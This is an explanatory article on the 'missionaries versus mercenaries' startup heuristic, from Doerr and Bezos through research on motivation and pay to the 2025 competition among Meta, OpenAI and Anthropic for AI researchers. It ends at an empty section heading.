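# Missionaries versus mercenaries: a startup heuristic and its use in the competition for AI researchers

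## What John Doerr and Jeff Bezos meant by missionaries and mercenaries

"Missionaries versus mercenaries" is a way of sorting company founders by what drives them. Missionaries work mainly for the company's purpose, though they may also want money, while mercenaries work mainly for money and sell or leave when offered enough. The American venture capitalist John Doerr popularised the contrast around 2000, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, used it to judge companies he thought of buying. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, applied it to employees while Meta was hiring OpenAI's researchers.

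Doerr was a partner at Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers, then the best-known venture capital firm in Silicon Valley. Such firms raise money from large institutions, buy shares in young companies and earn their return when a company lists on the stock market or another company buys it. They often have to decide whether to invest before a company has a product or customers, and the founder knows more about its prospects than they do. Broughman and Wansley (2023) explain in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that a fund's success depends on one or two "home runs", companies that grow at least tenfold. Investors therefore need some way to guess which founders might build one of these companies, and at that stage much of what they have to judge by is the founder's character.

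### Doerr's list

The fullest early version of the contrast comes from a talk Doerr gave in San Francisco on 31 March, at a conference of the Wharton business school. The school's journal, Knowledge at Wharton, reported it without giving the year, but Doerr cited a recent cover story in the magazine *Fast Company* that appeared in March 2000, which settles the date. He named five marks of a great venture, and leadership by missionaries was one of them. He then went through the differences in pairs:

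| | Mercenaries | Missionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by | paranoia | passion |
| Thinking | opportunistic | strategic |
| Pace | a sprint | a marathon |
| Focus | competitors and financial statements | customers and value statements |
| Leadership | bosses of wolf packs | mentors or coaches |
| Attitude | entitlement | contribution |
| Motive | a lust for making money | a desire to make meaning |

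Only the last row is strictly about motive. The others describe temperament or management style, and they need not go together. A founder can care deeply about a product and still watch competitors all day. A reader of the startup blog Venture Hacks, which later posted Doerr's slide, objected that studying competitors is critical and that Andy Grove of Intel had praised paranoia. The example was awkward for Doerr, who began his career at Intel and, according to GES 2016's *Doerr, John*, learned about running companies from Grove. Doerr also told the Wharton audience that the most important of his five marks was a sense of urgency, which fits poorly with the comparison to a marathon.

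In Doerr's list, money also motivates missionaries, but it comes second. He said at Wharton that missionaries recognise its importance, and at Stanford in 2005 he contrasted a "lust" for making money with an "interest" in making it. His slide has a small "(& money)" beside the words about making meaning. At one point in the Stanford talk, however, he came close to recommending indifference to pay, telling students to find a mission and take it on "even if no one paid you anything for it".

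### The dot-com setting

Doerr spoke three weeks after the Nasdaq share index had peaked, when few people knew that it had. He cited *Built to Flip* (2000), an article by the management writer Jim Collins. Flipping meant building a company only far enough to sell it. Collins described a former student who took a plan for an enduring company to Silicon Valley investors. One of them told her to come back with something she could take public or sell within 12 to 18 months.

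Collins reported that venture investment had run at about $6 billion a year for a decade and passed $17 billion in 1998. In the year to November 1999, he noted, the shares of ten companies with little or no profit rose more than 300 percent on their first day of trading. His complaint was as much moral as financial. He thought founders had gone from taking risks and contributing to feeling that they were owed wealth. Doerr draws a similar contrast between entitlement and contribution.

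But Collins did not think every company should last. He gave the example of Cardiometrics, which developed a device for measuring coronary disease and sold itself in 1997 to a firm with the distribution to reach millions of patients. The sale was sensible, and the people who made it cared about the work. By his account, selling a company is poor evidence that the sellers are mercenaries, but people who repeat the slogan tend to leave this out.

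The people making the complaint were part of the boom themselves. *Fast Company*'s founders sold the magazine in 2000 at what Collins, in *Fast Company's Greatest Hits* (2005), called "an Internet valuation". Doerr had for years called the growth of the computer industry the greatest legal accumulation of wealth in history. He later regretted the line because it might have drawn mercenaries to the Valley, and Techdirt's *John Doerr Regrets Remark* pointed out that he had then funded a number of them.

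### Komisar's book and the question of origin

In *Mercenaries and Missionaries*, a 2005 talk at Stanford, Doerr credited part of the idea to Randy Komisar's *The Monk and the Riddle*. Komisar was a lawyer who had worked at Apple and run several technology companies before becoming an adviser to startups. His book, reviewed in MIT Technology Review's *New Biz Classic* (May 2000), centres on an invented founder called Lenny, who wants to sell cheap caskets through a site named Funerals.com. Komisar warns him that investors will probably turn him down unless he seems passionate about the business. Lenny and his partner had first imagined an online community for grieving families, but dropped the idea because they could not see the profit in it.

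Lenny is following what Komisar calls the Deferred Life Plan, in which you first do what you have to do and then, eventually, what you want to do. Getting rich quickly looks like the fastest way through the first step. In passages reproduced in Rekhi's *The Monk and the Riddle by Randy Komisar*, Komisar objects to the plan partly because of the odds. Most ideas never get funded and most funded companies fail, so most people who defer never reach the second step, and some who do find they no longer know what they wanted. He also separates passion, which pulls people toward something, from drive, which pushes them toward what they feel obliged to do. Doerr adopted that distinction and assigned drive, along with paranoia, to the mercenary.

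It is unclear whether Doerr coined the two words. 25iq's *A Half Dozen Reasons Why Venture Capitalists Prefer Missionaries to Mercenaries* (2016) cites an unnamed venture capitalist who remembered Doerr already using them at a conference in 1998. If this one secondhand recollection, published about eighteen years later, is right, the metaphor is older than the published book.

The 2005 transcript quotes Doerr as saying that missionaries are "obsessed on the competition" and create an aristocracy of founders, the reverse of what he said at Wharton. This is evidently a slip by Doerr or the transcriber. A Stanford report of a talk he gave in March 2005, reposted in Emergic's *Good Entrepreneurs Are Missionaries* (2005), gives the usual version, in which mercenaries form the aristocracy and missionaries obsess over customers.

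### Bezos's test and his paradox

Bezos had ready access to the idea because Doerr sat on Amazon's board. According to *The Everything Store* (Stone, 2013), Kleiner Perkins paid $8 million for 13 percent of Amazon in the 1990s, and Bezos made it a condition that Doerr take the board seat himself rather than give it to a junior colleague.

In June 2010 Bezos told *Fortune* that he thought of the Kindle, Amazon's reading device, as a mission (Mangalindan 2010, *Jeff Bezos's mission*). "I strongly believe that missionaries make better products," he said. "They care more." He added that there has to be a business and it has to make sense, but that this isn't the reason to do it. The day before, Amazon had cut the Kindle's price from $259 to $189 to undercut the bookseller Barnes & Noble. Doerr's table has no category for a founder who talks about customers and prices against a competitor in the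 same week, and most successful founders probably do both.

By 2014, Bezos was applying the distinction to companies Amazon was buying. Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos' best piece of advice to entrepreneurs* reports that he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that he tries to work out whether a company's leader is a missionary, who loves the product and the customer, or a mercenary, who wants to "flip the company and make money". He added, "One of the great paradoxes is that the missionaries end up making more money". The Motley Fool's *This is Jeff Bezos's most important investing lesson* quotes a later version from a 2020 collection of his writings, in which the missionaries "usually" make more, a softer claim that is easier to defend.

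The test is a strange one for a buyer to apply, since every founder who meets with Amazon about an acquisition is there to discuss a sale. Bezos could hope to learn only why the founder is selling and whether he or she will still care about the product afterwards. That is narrower than Doerr's question and arguably easier to answer.

Bezos made the product claim most strongly in an interview with Foreign Affairs, where he said that the best products and services are "always built by missionaries". Later in the interview he said that words like "always" worry him a little. He also called luck and timing huge components of outsized success, including Amazon's. This weakens the paradox as advice, because if luck decides much of who gets very rich, a few rich missionaries are little evidence of what their motives contributed.

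### What an investor gains when a founder refuses to sell

Andy Rachleff, a co-founder of the venture firm Benchmark, offered an explanation for the paradox. In remarks that 25iq quotes, he places mercenaries in the middle of the bell curve of entrepreneurs. They don't necessarily fail, but they seldom have the patience to see an idea through, so they take early payouts and miss the really big outcome.

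25iq illustrates the distinction with Facebook. When the company was two years old, with about $30 million in revenue and no profit, Yahoo offered $1 billion for it. Two of the three board members, the investors Peter Thiel and Jim Breyer, leaned towards accepting. Mark Zuckerberg, who was 22 and owned a quarter of the shares, treated the board meeting about the offer as a formality. According to Thiel, Zuckerberg said he would just use the money to start another social network, and he rather liked the one he had.

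People tell this story because of how it ended. The blog 25iq describes a less comfortable one from its writer's own career. He worked obsessively for five years on Teledesic, a satellite internet company that raised close to $1 billion and reached a valuation of $3 billion but never brought its network into service.

A simple example shows why investors still prefer the Zuckerberg type. Suppose a founder owns 25 percent of a company, a fund owns 20 percent, and a buyer offers $100 million. If they sell, the founder gets $25 million and the fund gets $20 million. If they refuse, the company has a 10 percent chance of being worth $2 billion and a 90 percent chance of being worth nothing. Refusing is worth twice as much to each on average, but the founder has only one company and will most likely end up with nothing, while the fund owns pieces of many companies, so its gains on some can offset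 its losses on others. A founder who refuses out of love for the product therefore takes a personal risk that raises the fund's expected return.

Broughman and Wansley base their theory of venture capital on this gap. They argue that investors have to persuade cautious founders to keep taking risks. Preferred stock helps by giving investors a larger share of the proceeds in a disappointing sale, which makes a modest exit less attractive to the founder. Investors can also let founders sell some of their own shares early, so that they can afford to hold the rest for longer. Rachleff treats an early payout as a sign of a mercenary, but on this theory a partial payout can let a founder behave like a missionary. Venture investors told Fortune (2025) that they had seen no evidence that founders who cash out early work less hard, though these investors had approved such deals and were not neutral.

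Investors want a missionary who will eventually sell, but late and at a high price. *The Truth about Venture Capitalists (in 2007)*, an essay on the site of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, advises founders who would never sell not to raise venture capital.

### Four claims in one slogan

Doerr's and Bezos's remarks run together four claims that can be true or false separately.

The mildest claim is that founders differ in their main motivation. Hardly anyone disputes this, though many doubt that there are only two kinds of founder. *Mercenaries, Missionaries, and Crusaders*, from the venture firm NextView, sorts founders into three kinds and says that all three can build enduring companies.

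Observers may not be able to tell which founder is which. Once investors announce that they fund missionaries, every founder has a reason to sound like one, and Komisar's advice to Lenny was about how he came across. Founders may also misjudge themselves. In her Truthdig review of Stone's *The Everything Store*, Bethany McLean says that most mercenaries think they are missionaries, and cites Enron's Jeff Skilling as an example.

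Bezos is hard to classify. The journalist Chip Bayers, in *Bezos' Amazon* (2013), called Amazon the most mercenary of enterprises for the way it squeezed partners and undercut rivals, but he considered Bezos an utterly earnest missionary, chiefly about space travel. A former girlfriend had told Bayers, apparently as a joke, that Bezos's real aim was to earn enough from Amazon to build a space station. If she was right, Bezos was on the Deferred Life Plan. Stone concluded that Amazon "is both missionary and mercenary". Bayers and Stone are also judging how a company behaves, which is different from what its founder wants, and people easily use the two words for both.

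Another claim is that missionaries build better products, which Bezos explained by saying that they care more. The last claim is that they also earn more. Collins had said much the same in 2000 of those who set out to make a lasting contribution. Better products do not guarantee higher earnings, since a devoted founder can make something excellent that few people will pay for. In Rachleff's argument, patience alone would produce the occasional fortune, regardless of product quality. "Earn more" could also refer to either the typical missionary or the average, which a few very large successes raise. Investors' returns depend on the average, but the typical case is more relevant to a founder deciding how to spend ten years.

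### From founders to employees

Doerr and Bezos drew this distinction about founders. Wansley (2021) defines a founder as someone who manages a startup, sits on its board and owns a large portion of its shares. Most employees do only some of the managing, don't sit on the board and don't own a large portion of the shares.

People in technology were nonetheless using the two words for staff well before Altman did. The Waiter's Pad's *What do you get when you cross a mercenary & missionary?* (2016) describes hearing them on podcasts as labels for two types of worker, the hired gun and the believer who does more than the job requires. The line about needing "teams of missionaries", which Investing 101's *Founder Ideology* says "supposedly" comes from Doerr, also applies the word to staff.

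The claim changes when it is applied to employees instead of founders. When Zuckerberg refused Yahoo's billion, he kept control of Facebook and a quarter of its future value. An employee who refuses a better-paid job keeps a salary and perhaps some stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. If the employee's loyalty makes the company more valuable, most of the gain goes to its main owners. Bezos's paradox is plausible for founders because they can get rich from the shares they did not sell. Employees with few shares mostly lack that opportunity, so being a missionary may simply mean accepting less money.

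Reeves (2017), in *Mercenaries*, made this complaint heatedly. He granted that people who believe in a company's potential will probably work harder for it. But he wrote that startup options are usually worthless, and that investors and executives arrange for employees to be paid last when a company is sold. He thought it hypocritical for venture capitalists, whose business is to seek outsized returns, to call staff greedy for negotiating, and he advised technology workers to be much more mercenary. He is right about the order of payment, at least in a disappointing sale, because holders of preferred stock are paid first. His advice fits less well at a company whose shares are already valuable and easy to sell, as he conceded in the case of Amazon. An employee of such a company may hold enough equity to think a little like an owner, which makes it hard to tell whether they stay for the mission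 or the money.

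## What studies of founders, pay and motivation show

### Judging founders after the fact

Founders' motives are as hard to judge as employees'. Most of the evidence for Doerr's and Bezos's claims is stories about famous founders, and people usually call a founder a missionary after the company has succeeded. Zuckerberg's refusal of Yahoo's $1 billion offer would probably look like stubbornness or greed, rather than devotion, if Facebook had faded as many social networks did.

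Judging founders' motives after the outcome is known can be badly misleading. Suppose 1,000 founders start companies, 100 succeed, and motive has no effect on which ones do. Journalists then label 80 percent of the successful founders missionaries, but only 40 percent of the failed ones, and call the rest mercenaries. Of the 440 labelled missionaries, 80 succeeded (18 percent), while of the 560 labelled mercenaries, 20 did (under 4 percent). Missionaries would seem about five times as likely to succeed, purely because of the labelling.

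To avoid this, researchers would have to record founders' motives at the start and then follow their companies. Two well-known projects each did part of this.

For *What Motivates Innovative Entrepreneurs?* (2020), Guzman, Oh and Sen worked with an MIT competition for startups that use technology to create economic opportunity. They randomly showed more than 14,000 entrepreneurs one of three messages. One promised a chance to make a difference in the world, another advertised more than $1.6 million in prize money, and a neutral one mentioned only technology. In the largest of the three experiments, which used email, men clicked 54.5 percent more often and women 31 percent less often after the money message than after the one about making a difference.

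Clicking takes little effort, so the researchers also tested the messages on 802 chief executives who had registered but not yet filled in the application, which took at least two hours. Compared with the social message, the money message raised men's odds of applying by 97 percent and lowered women's by 24 percent.

The neutral message did nearly as well with men as the money message, and raised their odds of applying by 85 percent over the social one. Guzman and colleagues found little difference between responses to the money and neutral messages, and concluded that men and women differed mainly in how they reacted to talk of social impact. These results don't show that the men were mercenaries. Doerr's missionary has a passion for a product and its customers, and might well prefer an email about technology to one about shared prosperity. The experiments also ended at the application stage,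 so they can't show whose companies did better.

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies tracked 167 young technology firms in Silicon Valley starting in 1994, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) sorted the first 100 by what founders expected would keep employees at the firm, how they planned to control the work, and what they looked for in hiring. One of the resulting types, the "commitment" model, relies on employees' attachment to the company itself and comes closest to a team of missionaries.

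About half the firms no longer existed after a decade. The law-firm consultancy Adam Smith, Esq. (2016) reports that a firm's employment model was strongly correlated with its success, even after the researchers allowed for age, size and access to venture capital. Hsu, Baron and colleagues found in *When (Organizational) Change Hurts* that companies that changed the founder's model were three times as likely to fail as those that kept it. Some of the companies that changed were probably in trouble already, since Hannan told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007) that companies often change how they manage people to cut costs. He also said that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company grows.

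None of this tests Doerr's claim directly, because the project classified founders by how they wanted to manage their staff, not by their own aims. A founder who hopes to sell within three years may still want a devoted team.

*What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2008) used survey data on more than 11,000 scientists and engineers in industry. It found that their motives predicted innovative performance even after controlling for effort, and that the desire for intellectual challenge had different effects from the desire for pay. Doerr's contrast has no obvious place for intellectual challenge, since a researcher can want hard problems without caring much about the employer's purpose or the money.

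### What scientists give up to publish

In economics, a compensating differential is the pay a worker gives up for valued features of a job. It is hard to measure because the most able people tend to get both better pay and better conditions. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, got around this by comparing different offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing postdoctoral posts and looking for permanent research jobs, and found 66 who had received 166 offers between them.

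Across the whole group, jobs that allowed scientists to publish paid about the same as jobs that did not. But when Stern compared the offers each scientist received, those that allowed publishing paid roughly 25 percent less, or about $15,000 a year based on the average offer of a little over $60,000.

The estimate is fragile because it depends on, at most, about a dozen offers that did not allow publishing. More than 90 percent of the offers allowed it, and Stern had usable salary data for only 123. The discount was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when he left out academic jobs. Stern controlled for promotion prospects and stock options, but scientists could still have accepted some of the discount as an investment in their careers, since publishing keeps them visible to other employers and may be worth money later.

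The same reasoning is even harder to apply to a single AI researcher. Suppose a researcher paid $10 million a year refuses an offer of $25 million. Her refusal suggests that her present job is worth at least $15 million a year to her beyond its pay. But if much of her pay is equity, and she expects its rising value to make the package worth $22 million, a preference worth $3 million is enough to explain her choice. That preference could come from good colleagues or doubts about the new employer as easily as from the mission.

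Leaving is just as ambiguous. A colleague who expects no such rise might value the mission at $12 million a year and still accept the $25 million. She counts as a mercenary under the slogan because she left for more money, even though she cared enough about the mission to turn down $20 million. We can't infer either woman's motive from her decision unless we also know what she expected her shares to be worth and what else she liked about the job.

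### What an employer gains from a shared mission

Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* explains why an employer should care whether workers share its mission. In the model, a worker carries out a project that either succeeds or fails, and more effort makes success more likely. The employer can't observe effort and can only pay a bonus for success. A worker who shares the employer's mission also gets some satisfaction from success, which is given a monetary value in the model.

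In the model, the probability of success equals the worker's effort, *e*, and the worker's cost of effort is *e*²/2. If the bonus is *b* and the satisfaction is *m*, the worker does best by choosing *e* = *b* + *m*, so a dollar of satisfaction motivates exactly as much as a dollar of bonus. If success is worth *v* to the employer, *v* is larger than *m*, and the worker has no good alternative, the employer does best by offering a bonus of (*v* − *m*)/2, which leads to effort of (*v* + *m*)/2.

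In an invented example, success is worth $600,000 to the employer. A worker who cares only about money gets a $300,000 bonus and succeeds 30 percent of the time. A worker who would pay $200,000 to see the project succeed gets a $200,000 bonus and succeeds 40 percent of the time. Matching workers to employers with the same mission therefore raises output, even with a smaller bonus.

Workers in Besley and Ghatak's model can care about different missions, so someone devoted to one employer's purpose may be much less motivated by another's. Doerr treated being a missionary as part of a founder's character, but in this model it depends partly on the employer, and a good match may not last. Besley and Ghatak note that an employer who might later change the mission will have trouble recruiting motivated people.

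The result changes when other employers pay well. The mission-driven employer then has to match what the worker could get elsewhere, minus the value of the satisfaction the worker gets from the job. Effort depends entirely on the outside offer, and the worker's devotion only reduces the bonus. This gives some support to Reeves's complaint that owners benefit when staff believe in the company.

Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone's type is "perfectly observable". Real employers have to rely largely on what applicants tell them, so applicants who want money have a reason to pose as missionaries, just as founders do with investors. Low pay discourages this because it leaves them little to gain. A company that offers both a mission and shares that could rise sharply gives them much more reason to pretend.

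Guzman and colleagues considered a similar problem in their experiment, that women might have responded to the social message to look like a good fit for the competition. They thought this unlikely to explain the results because the same pattern appeared in clicks that the entrepreneurs believed were private, a kind of evidence that interviewers don't have.

### Whether higher pay drives out the committed

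If pay attracts impostors, raising it might lower applicants' average commitment. This would be a selection effect, a change, caused by an employer's terms or message, in who applies or stays. Two field experiments in public service tested for it.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied the recruitment of community development agents for poor and often violent parts of Mexico. The government randomly assigned its 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos. The higher wage drew applicants who had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and who scored better on an intelligence test. They also scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about motivation for public service. Of the people selected for a job, 43 percent accepted at the lower wage and about 58 percent at the higher one.

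The evidence on motivation is weaker than the evidence on ability. Applicants described their own motives in an exam for a job they wanted, although the researchers found no sign that they had distorted their answers. The results on actual behaviour were mixed, and applicants at the higher-wage sites were about ten percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year. The study did not track how well the recruits performed on the job.

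Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, followed workers after they were hired, in an experiment that varied the advertised career prospects instead of pay. In 2010 Zambia was hiring health workers for remote villages. Recruitment posters in some districts stressed serving the community, and posters in others stressed promotion to jobs such as nurse or doctor. Once hired, everyone received the same information about careers and trained together for a year, so later differences in performance should come from who had applied.

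On average, the career posters attracted applicants who were more talented but less concerned with helping others. The most talented applicants, however, cared as much about helping as their counterparts elsewhere, and selection panels mostly chose from this group. These recruits made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25 percent.

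Ashraf and colleagues explain this by noting that very able people have good alternatives, so those who apply for a modest job in a remote village probably care about the work. They also cite a contrary result from Deserranno, who found that expectations of higher earnings discouraged prosocial candidates from applying for a job at a charity. That job combined health promotion with commercial activities, so it resembles work at an AI lab more closely than the Mexican or Zambian posts do.

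These results don't transfer easily to researchers earning millions. The Mexican experiment raised a low wage by a third, and only 14 percent of the applicants had a job when they applied. The extra money may have decided whether they could afford to take the post, which is hardly a concern for someone choosing between $10 million and $25 million. AI labs also approach particular researchers by name, so the average applicant matters less to them than to either government.

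A missionary could also accept very high pay in order to donate the extra money to her cause. Besley and Ghatak doubt that donating fully substitutes for doing the work, because people may value their own involvement. Still, a researcher who thought donating $15 million a year would do more good than her own work could leave for entirely missionary reasons.

The Zambian explanation may apply best to AI labs, but it concerns the gap between a job's pay and what recruits could earn elsewhere. People who join the highest bidder give up no money, so their acceptance is little evidence of their commitment. A lab that pays $10 million to people who could earn $25 million elsewhere may attract more committed staff, even though both salaries are enormous, but only if the staff don't expect their equity to make up the difference.

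## Meta's offers, Altman's memo and the movement of researchers since 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta became the highest bidder for AI researchers. Its latest model had failed to meet expectations, according to The Decoder (2025), and Mark Zuckerberg wanted to catch up quickly. That June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which labels training data for AI models, for a 49 percent stake. *Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as 'Distasteful,' Says OpenAI Remains Mission-Driven* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Scale's 28-year-old co-founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal. He took charge of a new group meant to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities.

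Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself, reportedly at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. The venture capitalist Deedy Das, who had heard from several of the people Zuckerberg approached, told Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*, that offers started at about $2 million a year. Several researchers had still chosen OpenAI or Anthropic. Das thought that "a lot more people are mercenary than they let on", but also that many already had too much money to be swayed by more. If so, their wealth may explain their refusals as much as devotion to a mission does. They may also have had doubts about Meta, which had laid off about 3,600 employees earlier that year. One researcher told Goldman that people no longer trusted the company.

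The first known departures from OpenAI came on 26 June, when Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who ran its Zurich office, announced that they were joining Meta. OpenAI had hired all three from Google DeepMind the previous December. If they were mercenaries for leaving OpenAI, the same label might apply to their earlier move from Google DeepMind.

Two days later Bloomberg reported that four more were leaving: Shengjia Zhao, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren. An OpenAI engineer, Cheng Lu, called this a "huge loss" in a post he later deleted, and said he was disappointed that the company's leaders had not kept them. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff it felt as if "someone has broken into our home and stolen something", according to EMARKETER. In July *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted ten former OpenAI employees among at least 16 scientists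 and engineers Meta had hired. The ten were a small share of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees, but several had led work on its main models.

### What Meta offered

In mid-June Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. Beyer called the figure "fake news" when it came to his own move. *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta* (Gerut, 2025) also records a commenter's guess that Altman had named a huge sum so that recruits would feel underpaid by Meta's real offers. Beyer agreed that it was "a brilliant move".

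Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said only a few people hired for leadership roles received very large packages, which were not simple cash bonuses. WIRED then reported offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) gathered other figures from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and Bloomberg.

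| Reported offer | Who reported it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonuses, and more in yearly pay | Altman | Beyer: untrue of him. Bosworth: $100 million was total pay, for a few people |
| Up to $300 million over four years | WIRED | Meta's spokesman: false |
| $250 million over four years, to Matt Deitke, aged 24 | New York Times | Meta declined to comment on recruits' pay |
| About $200 million over several years, to Ruoming Pang of Apple | Bloomberg | Meta declined to comment on recruits' pay |
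| As much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, to Andrew Tulloch | Wall Street Journal | Meta's spokesman: "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

Bosworth disputed the signing bonuses and the number of people involved, but he acknowledged that some recruits had received offers worth $100 million in total. By comparison, Meta's best-paid top executive received $25.5 million in 2024. WIRED reported that at least ten of the very large offers went to people at OpenAI, while *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* states that none of the ten who moved had been offered $300 million. Both can be true if the people who received the largest offers turned them down.

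Recruits also could not count on receiving the full headline amounts. Much of the pay was in Meta shares. Bloomberg reported that the grants usually depended on performance and could take more than four years to vest, or become the employee's property, though WIRED reported that some shares vested immediately.

### Altman's message to staff

On 30 June Zuckerberg announced the members of his new lab, and Altman responded in a Slack message to employees, which WIRED obtained. He wrote that Meta had hired a few great people but had missed its first choices and "had to go quite far down their list". He said he was proud that the AI industry was so devoted to its mission. He expected there would always be some mercenaries, but predicted that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He added that OpenAI cared about building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across most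 tasks) "in a good way", while other companies saw it as a means to another end.

*Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg's AI recruitment drive* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI shares had much more upside than Meta's, which closed at a record $738.09 that day. He also told staff that OpenAI was reviewing pay across its research organisation and would do so fairly, rather than only for the people Meta had approached.

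OpenAI had been making counteroffers for some time before the pay review, although Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* treats the review as a stunning admission that the mission was no longer enough. Earlier in 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI had offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and additional equity of $20 million or more, to stop staff from joining Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The message also does not contradict itself, since a missionary in Doerr's sense may want money too. Someone who believes that OpenAI will succeed at its mission has good reason to expect its shares to rise.

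Altman's argument about shares would work equally well on a mercenary. It is strongest for employees with unvested equity, which they would lose by leaving, while those who already own their shares can usually keep them and take Meta's money too. If people stayed because Altman persuaded them that OpenAI's shares were the better investment, he kept some mercenaries, and they would have contributed to whatever OpenAI later achieved.

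Altman's claim about Meta's list is hard to check, because only Meta knows whom it wanted most. But it fits poorly with Zuckerberg's decision to put Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, in charge of the new lab's research agenda. That decision came within weeks after Altman joked that he'd lost track of how many OpenAI people Meta had tried to make its chief scientist.

### The case for going to Meta

Zuckerberg's case for Meta went beyond pay. In his announcement he argued that Meta could afford the computing power that superintelligence would require, had delivered products to billions of people, and had a structure that let it take big risks. He was planning a lab of about 50 people. Calcalist reports that some offers included guaranteed access to the most advanced AI hardware. That access may be worth more than a bonus to a researcher whose ideas can only be tested on thousands of chips.

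In Besley and Ghatak's model, motivation depends on the match between worker and employer. A researcher may care deeply about building advanced AI but hardly at all about which company does it. For her, a better-equipped lab is a better place to pursue the same mission, and the higher pay is a bonus. Altman replied that Meta would lose interest and move on to its "next flavor of the week". Jackson finds some basis for this in Meta's costly turn to virtual reality in 2021. Some OpenAI employees told WIRED they worried that they might have less influence at Meta than they already had.

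### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI soon paid more. Chen told WIRED that the company was "recalibrating comp", and Quartz describes last-minute counteroffers and personal efforts to keep people. In August, just before launching GPT-5, OpenAI announced bonuses for about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of its staff. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*, top researchers were to receive several million dollars each and engineers hundreds of thousands, in quarterly payments over two years. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*, reports a message in which Altman attributed the bonuses to "movement in the market".

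In December OpenAI dropped its rule that new employees had to work six months before any of their equity vested. The company wanted to encourage new staff to take risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The change also meant that employees who left within six months would no longer forfeit all their equity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's stock pay for 2025 averaged $1.5 million across some 4,000 employees, or about $6 billion in all. Meta's campaign can't explain all of that, because OpenAI's stock pay had already grown more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion.

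Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would not respond to Meta's offers individually. Anthropic assigns each recruit a level and does not negotiate it. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei said that if Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dartboard and hits your name", you don't deserve ten times the pay of an equally skilled colleague. Another reason for the policy is that matching outside offers would encourage all employees to seek them.

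Amodei said that many of his employees had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", but Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin both left Anthropic for Meta. Sohail reports in *Anthropic Co-Founder Says Meta Attempted The Same Multi-Million-Dollar Tactic* that Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, told an interviewer he didn't blame people who accepted Meta's offers.

Employees who stayed at Anthropic weren't necessarily giving up much money. In the same interview, Amodei said that the company's revenue, evidently annualized, had grown from $1 billion to well above $4 billion in the first half of 2025. Employees with equity in a company growing that fast may have stayed for the mission, the shares or both, like the invented researcher who turned down $25 million.

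Altman doubted that the people Meta was chasing were so rare. He told CNBC that August that companies were betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to find the few remaining ideas needed for superintelligence, but that tens or hundreds of thousands of people might be able to do the work (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). Industry insiders had estimated that fewer than 1,000 people were qualified. Altman had an interest in the larger estimate because it makes losing ten people look less serious.

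### What the retention figures measure

The most widely quoted evidence of loyalty comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analysed hiring and employment trends in technology. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported the firm's results on 3 June 2025. Anthropic had retained 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic.

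These figures predate Meta's campaign, so they can't show how anyone responded to it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) nonetheless presents them alongside Amodei's account of staff who refused Meta's offers, and many readers probably took the figures as proof of his account.

If SignalFire counted everyone hired in the two-year window, its comparison between companies also favors fast-growing ones, because their recruits have had less time to leave. For example, if two companies each lose 2 percent of their recruits a month, the one that hired them a year ago still has about 78 percent, while the one that hired them six months ago has about 89 percent.

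Meta's figure covers the whole company, which is huge and had just dismissed thousands of people, rather than its AI researchers alone. DeepMind's may partly reflect its contracts, which reportedly bar some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months after they leave, on full pay. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference. But people also liked Anthropic for the freedom it gave researchers and the quality of its models, and the percentages can't separate the effect of these attractions from that of its mission.

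### Who moved in 2026

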